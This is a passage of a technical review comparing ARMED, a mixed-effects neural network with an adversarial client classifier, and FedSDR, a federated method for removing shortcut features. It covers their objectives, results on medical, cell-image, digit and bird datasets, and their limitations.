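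Here $\hat y_M$ is the prediction from both parts together and $\hat y_F$ is the prediction from the shared part alone. The third term trains the shared part to prevent the adversary from identifying the client. The last term keeps $q(U)$, the distribution of the client-specific weights, close to $p(U)$, a normal distribution centered at zero.

The usual proposal for a new client is to use only the shared part of the model. ARMED instead uses another classifier to estimate which known clients the new example resembles, then applies a weighted mixture of their adjustments.

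Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the shared part ignores misleading features. The task was to predict which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease within two years, and the clients were 20 medical sites. They added five artificial features, called probes, to the 37 real ones. The probes were related to the site and to the chance of a positive label but had no medical meaning. They then ranked all the features by how strongly each affected the model's output.

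Three of the five probes were among the ten most important features for each of a plain network, a network that received the site as an input, and ARMED without its adversary. One probe was in the top ten for a network trained only with the adversary, and none were for the full ARMED model. The researchers report a p-value of 0.031 for ARMED ranking the probes lower than the next-best models did. This is 1/32, rounded, the smallest p-value a one-sided sign test on five probes can give.

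This is good evidence that the adversary and the separate client weights work better together than either does alone. But the ranking for ARMED covers only its shared part. The client-specific part has its own weights on the input features, so it could still use the probes. The ranking also measures feature importance, not accuracy on new sites.

A simulation with known answers shows why a model that relies less on client identity can be less accurate. It used ten artificial clients and two added probes. The network that received the client as an input was the most accurate, at 76.4%, followed by ARMED at 74.5% and plain training at 72.1%. ARMED gave the probes much less weight relative to the real features, but the probes were still useful for prediction because the same ten clients appeared in training and testing.

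For known clients, ARMED addresses the objection about legitimate differences by storing them in the second part of its network. In the Alzheimer's data, the basic adjustment for each site had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of patients there who developed the disease, which means this part had learned each site's label frequencies. The network is still looking up client identity, but in a part that developers can inspect or switch off.

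### Comparison with plain training on new sites

Nguyen and colleagues compared their method with plain training on three tasks, each with known and new clients. The first is the Alzheimer's forecast, with 34 new sites. The second is diagnosing Alzheimer's from brain scans, with 12 training sites and 51 new ones. The third is judging from microscope images how likely cancer cells are to spread. Its clients are the days the images were taken, with 13 for training and 11 new. The table gives the AUC.

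| Method | Forecast: known | Forecast: new | Scans: known | Scans: new | Cells: known | Cells: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.884 | 0.806 | 0.703 | 0.603 | 0.817 | 0.773 |
| Client as an input | 0.866 | 0.796 | 0.901 | 0.538 | not tested | not tested |
| Adversary only | 0.811 | 0.723 | 0.823 | 0.652 | 0.777 | 0.759 |
| ARMED | 0.926 | 0.837 | 0.900 | 0.645 | 0.869 | 0.789 |
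| ARMED without adversary | 0.919 | 0.838 | 0.816 | 0.655 | 0.876 | 0.791 |

Plain training beat the adversary-only network on new clients in two of the three tasks. The exception was the brain scans, for which the researchers had deliberately chosen training sites where scanner type was related to diagnosis. This fits the idea that removing client identity helps when the source is a strong false clue and hurts otherwise. The adversary-only network is the shared part of ARMED trained alone, so these scores suggest that using only the shared part for new clients would often be worse than plain training.

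Giving the network the scan site as an input raised its score on known sites by almost 20 points and lowered it on new sites by 6.5. The table shows the version that received the site at every convolutional layer. A version that received it only near the end scored 0.654 on known sites and 0.587 on new ones. For new sites, these networks received an estimated mixture of similar known sites. On scans from new sites, two earlier mixed-effects methods also did worse than plain training, scoring 0.517 and 0.534.

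ARMED beat plain training in all six columns, but its advantage on new clients was only 1.6 to 4.2 points. For the scans, the 95% intervals overlap heavily (0.606 to 0.684 for ARMED and 0.531 to 0.675 for plain training). The intervals for the forecast and the scans come from repeated training and don't account for how results might change with different held-out sites.

The adversary didn't contribute to these gains. On new clients, ARMED did slightly better without it in every task. Nguyen and colleagues still recommend keeping it, because without it the shared part relied more on the probes. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn which features matter, but a company that only wants accurate predictions for new clients has less reason to include it.

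ARMED's performance on new clients depends heavily on how well it matches them to known ones. When the researchers assigned known sites to new clients at random, the score on new clients fell to 0.551 for the scans and 0.712 for the cells, both well below plain training. For the forecast, it fell only to 0.830. A help desk classifier that applied patterns learned from the wrong businesses could likewise do worse than one that used no business-specific patterns.

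ARMED takes about 1.5 to 2 times as long to train as a plain network, and its developers advise caution with fewer than four clients. *UQ-ARMED* (2022), which builds on an earlier version of the method, describes "several substantial limitations" that restrict its practical use, for example in medicine.

### Finding shortcuts by comparing clients

*Learning Personalized Causally Invariant Representations for Heterogeneous Federated Clients* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduces FedSDR, a federated learning method designed to remove shortcuts while keeping what is particular to each client. It gives each client its own model instead of one shared model.

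FedSDR assumes that a shortcut's relation to the label changes with the conditions under which the data were collected, which the researchers call *environments*. For a help desk, the environments might be different months. A "sent from the app" tag might be associated with login problems in the month after an app release and unrelated to them in other months, while a client's own vocabulary would keep the same meaning every month.

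In the first step, the clients work together to find the shortcut features $\Psi$ by minimising

$$R(\omega(\Psi)) - \lambda\, \ell_{\text{dis}}(\Psi).$$

The first term is the error of a classifier $\omega$ that uses these features. The second measures how much classifiers trained in different environments disagree given the same features. Minimising the whole expression therefore selects features that predict the label, but in different ways in different environments.

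In the second step, each client $u$ trains its own features $\Phi_u$ and classifier $\omega_u$ by minimising

$$R(\omega_u(\Phi_u)) + \gamma\, I(\Phi_u; \Psi^\star \mid Y),$$

where $\Psi^\star$ is the result of the first step. The term $I$ is the information that the client's features share with the shortcut features once the label is known. FedSDR approximates it with a kind of correlation, which can be zero even when some dependence remains.

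Tang and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, the first step finds all the shortcut features and nothing else. The features must combine linearly, there must be more training environments than shortcut dimensions, and every client must have the same label frequencies. To meet the last condition, Tang and colleagues suggest training the first step on a selected subset of the data.

FedSDR assumes that, once the label and the environment are known, the shortcut carries no information about the client. This is the assumption that matters most for client metadata, and a client identifier violates it completely. FedSDR is thus designed for shortcuts that clients share, and it offers no guarantee against identity lookup.

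One experiment used coloured handwritten digits, which the model had to sort into 0–4 and 5–9. Each of the eight simulated clients had images of only four digits. In training, the colour matched the correct class for 80% of images at some clients and 90% at others. The researchers then tested the same clients at eleven match rates from 0% to 100%. A second experiment used birds on land or water backgrounds.

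| Method | Digits: worst | Digits: average | Birds: worst | Birds: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model, plain training | 3.4% | 51.0% | 54.1% | 68.0% |
| Shared model fine-tuned for each client | 15.4% | 55.0% | 54.4% | 69.7% |
| Shared model that drops client differences | 47.3% | 48.4% | 61.2% | 70.9% |
| FedSDR | 53.9% | 55.6% | 65.3% | 73.2% |

The plain model followed the colour almost every time, so it was nearly always wrong when the colours were reversed. FedSDR avoided this. It also beat the method that discards all differences between clients, which supports the claim that FedSDR keeps some legitimate ones. But when the researchers split each client's data among ten smaller clients, FedSDR's worst score on the digits was 50.4%, while guessing would score 50%.

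FedSDR also loses a lot of accuracy when clients' data don't change after training. Its best score on the digits can't have been above 73%, given its worst score and its average over eleven tests. A rule that used only colour would score 90% if colour matched the label as often as it did for some clients in training. Plain training would then be the better choice for a company whose clients keep their habits.

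FedSDR is also difficult to tune. The researchers chose the settings for it and its competitors on validation data in which the colour matched the class only 10% of the time, so they already had examples of the shortcut failing. The result depends heavily on the penalty weight $\gamma$. On the bird data, the worst score was 43.8% without the penalty, 65.3% at the chosen value of 1.4, and 48.3% at 10. A company that doesn't know how its data will change would have trouble finding the right value.

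In a simulation built to satisfy the linear theory, with 100 clients and 5,000 test environments, FedSDR's lowest accuracy was 92.5%, while none of the six other methods that train a model for each client had a lowest accuracy above 22%. But five of those six had slightly higher average accuracy than FedSDR, at 96.3% to 98.8% compared with 96.1%.
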